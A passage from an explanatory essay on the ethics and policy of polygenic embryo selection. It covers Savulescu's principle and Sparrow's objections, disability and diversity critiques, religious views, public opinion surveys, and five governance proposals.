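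In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) restate the principle as a "significant moral reason". Other reasons can outweigh it, which largely answers the complaint that the principle is too strict but makes the principle less radical. Other philosophers have proposed weaker rules. *First, Do No Harm* combines two of them, under which parents need only choose a "good enough" child and should consider how the child will affect other people.

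A "good enough" rule would mean excluding the worst embryos and choosing freely among the rest. Lencz and colleagues calculated that excluding only extreme scores prevents much less disease than choosing the lowest score, so this rule would give up most of the medical benefit.

### Whether everyone would choose the same child

Sparrow's best-known objection is that an obligation to choose the "best" child allows no variety. If everyone met it, they would all choose the same kind of child, and if scientists ever identified an embryo with the best possible genes, every couple would have to implant a clone of it. He thinks people objected to the old eugenics partly because of this goal, and not only because states used force.

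Prejudice makes the problem worse, because fair-skinned children may have easier lives in a racist society, and the principle would then require parents who could select for skin colour to choose them. Savulescu argued that selection for boys would correct itself, because a shortage of women would eventually make life worse for men. Sparrow replies that selection for skin colour would not, because a minority doesn't gain bargaining power by shrinking. Savulescu also answers that society should fight discrimination directly and leave parents legally free, but under the principle they would still have a moral duty to go along with the prejudice.

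Savulescu and Kahane reply that selection should aim at a child's expected well-being, which depends on the person and the circumstances, and that their principle "does not privilege the normal". A trait that helps in one setting may be useless in another. Couples also choose only among their own embryos, so two couples who followed the principle perfectly would still have very different children.

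Even universal selection for IQ would leave people almost as varied as before, which supports the defenders on this point. But most parents would still select in the same direction on most traits, and a company's health index would apply one definition of "best" to all its customers. The objection is therefore stronger against a shared index than against parents who decide for themselves.

Sparrow also shows why no index can simply measure a good life. If the goal is pleasure, parents should select for cheerful brain chemistry, and if it is satisfied desires, they should prefer unambitious children who are easy to please. Trying to keep a child's options open doesn't settle which traits to select either, because no child can have the build of both a jockey and a basketball player. A list of goods such as love, wisdom and beauty is more plausible, but people would never agree on how to weight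 them. Indexes based on years of healthy life avoid this dispute by leaving out most of what people value.

### Disability as a matter of circumstances

The disability critique of prenatal screening also applies to the choice of objective. If a deaf child's prospects are worse mainly because schools lack interpreters, a score for expected well-being partly measures the schools. Sparrow adds that selection can change those prospects. As with Down syndrome, fewer deaf births could mean fewer services, and Deaf culture would shrink. Parents who declined to screen for deafness would then face a harder life with a deaf child than they would today.

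Savulescu and Kahane accept that circumstances matter, and define a disability as a condition that tends to make a particular person's life worse in particular circumstances. If a condition does no harm in those circumstances, parents have no reason to avoid it, however unusual it is. This is a good answer to the charge that selection enforces normality, but it does not answer the critics' main complaint that parents who follow the principle adapt to an unfair society and so reduce the pressure to change it.

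The complaint is hard to press against a couple, who cannot wait for better schools before transferring an embryo. It is more reasonable against a company or agency that sets one disability weight for thousands of families. Such a body could at least base its weights on ratings by people who have the condition, and give them a say in which conditions belong on the list.

### The value of different minds

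A society may need a mix of temperaments that no parent would deliberately produce. Suppose most parents want a child who is moderately cautious. Each choice is sensible, but a generation with fewer risk-takers and fewer worriers might start fewer companies and miss more dangers. In *Great minds think different* (2019), Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu describe this as a trade-off between "what is best for each and what is good for all". Savulescu, the main defender of choosing the best child, accepts that these choices could have a social cost.

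Gyngell and Easteal, by contrast, argue in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement* that wide access to technologies that improve thinking would probably increase the variety of minds. This is more plausible for tools that adults choose for themselves than for embryo scores, because only a few mental traits have usable scores.

Selection could also make some diagnoses much rarer. NPR's *Can doctors test embryos for autism?* (2026) lists autism and bipolar disorder among the conditions that screening companies promise to cover. If every couple chose the lowest-risk of five embryos, using a score that explains 10% of the variation in liability, the prevalence of a condition that affects 1% of people could fall to about 0.5%, ignoring failed transfers. If only 9% of births involved such selection, prevalence would fall to about 0.95%.

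Symons (2015), in *The Bioethics of Genetic Diversity*, describes a later article in which Sparrow, though critical of eugenics, asks whether arguments from diversity could have authoritarian implications. Even if this variety is valuable, a society that needed people with a certain condition would have to discourage some parents from avoiding it, and their children would bear the burden. The argument from diversity is therefore a good reason to watch for large changes, but a poor reason to refuse embryo selection to a couple who fear a serious illness.

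### Religious and conservative objections

For many religious and conservative critics, no objective would make embryo selection acceptable. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) regard an embryo as a human life with the same worth as any other. On this view, discarding an embryo because of a test result does not prevent a disease. They quote the magazine editor Ari Schulman: "Embryo screening prevents disease by killing the patient." More accurate scores would not meet their objection, which is to sorting embryos at all.

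Supporters can reply that IVF already produces more embryos than patients use, and that ranking them changes which are left over, not how many. That is true if a patient would have created the same number anyway, but Waters and colleagues point out that a patient who wants a higher score has a reason to create more. The reply also doesn't address the objection to leaving any embryo frozen.

A second objection concerns parents' love. The Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington (EPPC, 2025) fears that parents will stop seeing a child as a gift and become consumers "looking for a product made to order". Waters and colleagues cite a psychologist who told *Wired* that some young people whose parents had selected donors or embryos felt like "projects, not persons". These are anecdotes from one psychologist's practice, and ambitious parents put similar pressure on children they conceived naturally.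 Nobody has yet compared selected children with others, so the fear remains untested.

Waters and colleagues also ask what parents in the 1950s would have selected for, and suggest height and conformity. Parents today might favour emotional stability or thinness. Such shifts in taste are a strong argument against fixing an objective for long, whatever one's view of the embryo, because a child lives for decades with a choice shaped by the tastes of the year it was made.

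Religious opinion varies. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* reports a survey of Muslim undergraduates in which 55% disagreed with polygenic embryo screening and 21% agreed. One student thought screening went "against Allah's will". Another thought people should accept the technology unless it conflicted with their religion.

### What people say they want

Survey answers about embryo selection depend heavily on the question. For *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), Meyer, Tan and colleagues surveyed 6,823 American adults in January 2022. They randomly assigned each person to questions about polygenic screening, gene editing or a course for the SAT, a college entrance test. They asked how likely people were to use the service to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. They told respondents to assume that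 the service was free and, for the two genetic services, that it was safe and that they were already having IVF.

On average, people put their chance of using polygenic screening at 43%, compared with 34% for gene editing and 69% for an SAT course. For screening, 38% said they were more likely than not to use it. Meyer and colleagues did not ask how willing people were to select against disease, but 58% had no moral objection to screening for "medical and nonmedical traits".

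The researchers also told some respondents that nine in ten parents used the service and others that one in ten did. Willingness to use screening was 5 percentage points higher in the first group. The effect is modest, but it suggests that a popular objective could become more popular simply because other parents had adopted it.

Selecting against disease is less controversial than selecting for traits. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,435 Americans. Of these, 77% approved of choosing embryos by their risk of physical illness and 72% by their risk of psychiatric illness. Only 36% approved of choosing by behavioural traits and 30% by physical traits. More people approved of parents using the screening results to prepare for a child than to select one.

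A smaller experiment by the same team suggests that many of these opinions are not firm. The researchers showed 192 people a list of 13 concerns, such as false expectations and eugenics, either before or after asking their opinion of screening. Among those who saw the concerns first, 43% approved, compared with 71% of the others. More of them were undecided (43% compared with 19%), but only slightly more disapproved (14% compared with 10%).

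People may also distinguish less between diseases and traits than most surveys suggest. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues asked some people whether they would test for four attributes, and showed others the test results for pairs of embryos and had them choose between the two. The figures below, for 1,467 American adults, come from the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026).

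| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in the chance of picking an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

The pattern was similar among 623 adults in China. Savulescu, the study's senior author, concludes that rules should depend on how a trait affects a child's life, not on whether it has a medical label. The choices partly support him, since people avoided a raised risk of low IQ more than a raised risk of vision impairment. But the study presented all four predictions in the same clear format, although real scores for behaviour are much weaker. The choices also don't show that people want companies to offer the test, since someone might refuse it because they know they would act on the result.

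Wording probably explains some of the conflict between polls. Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports that four in five American voters have at least some concerns about the future of embryo screening. Such concern is compatible with majority approval, because Furrer and colleagues found widespread concern among people who mostly approved.

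Capalbo and colleagues conclude that American IVF patients, like the public, seem positive about polygenic screening, while health professionals doubt its usefulness and worry about counselling. Outside the United States, the closest evidence is often about gene editing. *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing* (Ormond, Kijewski and colleagues, 2026), a survey with 3,855 responses, reports that 76% agreed with editing a patient's genes to cure a life-threatening disease, but only 9% agreed with doing so to improve cognitive ability. Support for editing embryos was lower in every case.

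Citizens' juries give people time to learn before they answer. In 2022, a British jury of 21 people with experience of genetic conditions spent four days discussing embryo editing. Most voted to ask the government to consider allowing it for serious conditions. No jury seems to have considered which traits an embryo score should favour.

### Parents, clinicians, companies, the state or the public

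Parents have the strongest claim to choose a particular embryo. They know their family's illnesses, and they will raise the child. Their mistakes are also less likely than a single authority's to all go in the same direction. But choices that are sensible for each family can be bad for everyone. *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* (Gyngell and Douglas, 2014) examines a system in which parents select genes with little state interference, and uses height as one example. As with competition over IQ, every couple can select for height without any child getting ahead of the others. Defenders of parental choice can answer that private tutoring has the same problem and few people would ban it. A government could restrict selection for the few traits where competition is clearly wasteful and leave the rest to parents.

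Clinicians can protect patients from choices that risk too much for too little benefit. *Molecular Genetics and Reproductive Genomic Medicine in Cleft Lip and Palate* describes the conflict a clinician faces when a patient wants to discard a viable embryo because its risk score is marginally higher, which may deprive her of a pregnancy for an uncertain benefit. But training in embryology doesn't qualify a doctor to judge whether long life matters more than intelligence. Doctors could avoid that question by advising only on what they know, the chance of a birth and the reliability of the test.

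Companies have the data and can correct an index faster than a legislature. They also profit from making differences between embryos look important, and their default weights can influence customers who never think about the weighting. A company can fairly reply that dissatisfied customers may override its index or go elsewhere, as Larkin did with her spreadsheet, but those options help only customers who can see the weights and have time to set their own.

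Only the state can act for people outside the clinic, including later generations, and an elected government is more accountable than a company. The obvious objection is the history of state eugenics, in which democracies such as the United States and Sweden sterilised people, as dictatorships did. Even a mild aim such as saving health care costs would treat some children as a burden. The reply is that a state can limit selection without stating what kind of children it wants. British law, for example, lists the permitted reasons for testing and does not rank healthy embryos.

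Public deliberation could help a legislature decide where those limits should be. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Meyer and colleagues do not think a short survey can replace considered judgement, and the experiment with the 13 concerns supports that view. However, the organisers of a citizens' jury choose its question and witnesses, and a majority may be too quick to approve selection against a minority's condition. Reserving places for disabled people and publishing dissenting opinions would reduce that risk, and the jury's verdict could remain advisory.

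Some of these claims are compatible. Parents could choose among embryos within limits that a legislature sets after public deliberation, while clinicians advise on the pregnancy and companies supply predictions without ranking the embryos. The hard cases would be those where the law stopped parents from avoiding something they sincerely thought would harm their child.

### Five proposals

**Letting parents set the weights** would move the value judgement from the company's software to the parents. A company could withhold the ranking until the couple had entered their weights, then show how far the first embryo led the second. This would preserve much of the variety that a default ranking removes. It would not correct errors in the scores, and parents could still all want the same things.

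**Limiting scores to serious disease** would end the sale of IQ and height rankings and match what most Americans say they approve of. A regulator would have to define "serious", and the choices in Awad and colleagues' study suggest that the public would not always put medical conditions first. The limit would not satisfy critics who object on disability grounds, and it might strengthen their objection, because the state would be listing the conditions it thought worth avoiding.

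**Publishing objectives** would require each company to disclose its weights, where they came from and when they changed. Researchers could then calculate how often two companies would choose different embryos from the same set. Waters and colleagues, who oppose selection altogether, also call for transparent oversight, so both sides might support a disclosure rule. Few patients would read the details, though, and a company could publish an objective that most people disliked.

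Monitoring births for drift would work best inside clinics, because a change in the national average would be hard to detect. If one in ten American IVF patients used the same score to choose the best of five embryos, the national average for that score would rise by about 0.002 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by comparing newborns from two different years, researchers would need to test about 3.5 million babies in each year, nearly every birth in the country.

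A registry could instead compare each transferred embryo with the average for all of that couple's embryos. This gap, averaged over many couples, is called the selection differential. In this example it would be about 0.08 standard deviations, which fewer than 500 transfers would be enough to detect. The registry would need the embryos' genetic data and the patients' consent. It could show which traits parents were selecting for, but someone else would have to decide whether the change was harmful.

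**Public funding** would remove the price barrier for IVF patients. At Orchid's 2025 price, testing five embryos for each of the 100,158 IVF babies in the 2024 American figures would have cost about $1.25 billion. Including patients who did not have a baby would raise the total. Some inequality would remain. The scores would still work less well for people of non-European ancestry, and about 97% of American births would involve no selection. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, which told everyone to assume screening was free, graduates put their chance of using it at 48%, compared with 40% for people without a degree.

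Funding would also increase the effect on the population, because more patients would select embryos. The funder would have to decide which scores to pay for. A health service could reduce the effect by paying only for disease scores that researchers had tested within families, and only for couples at high risk. Selection for other traits would then remain available mainly to people who could afford it.
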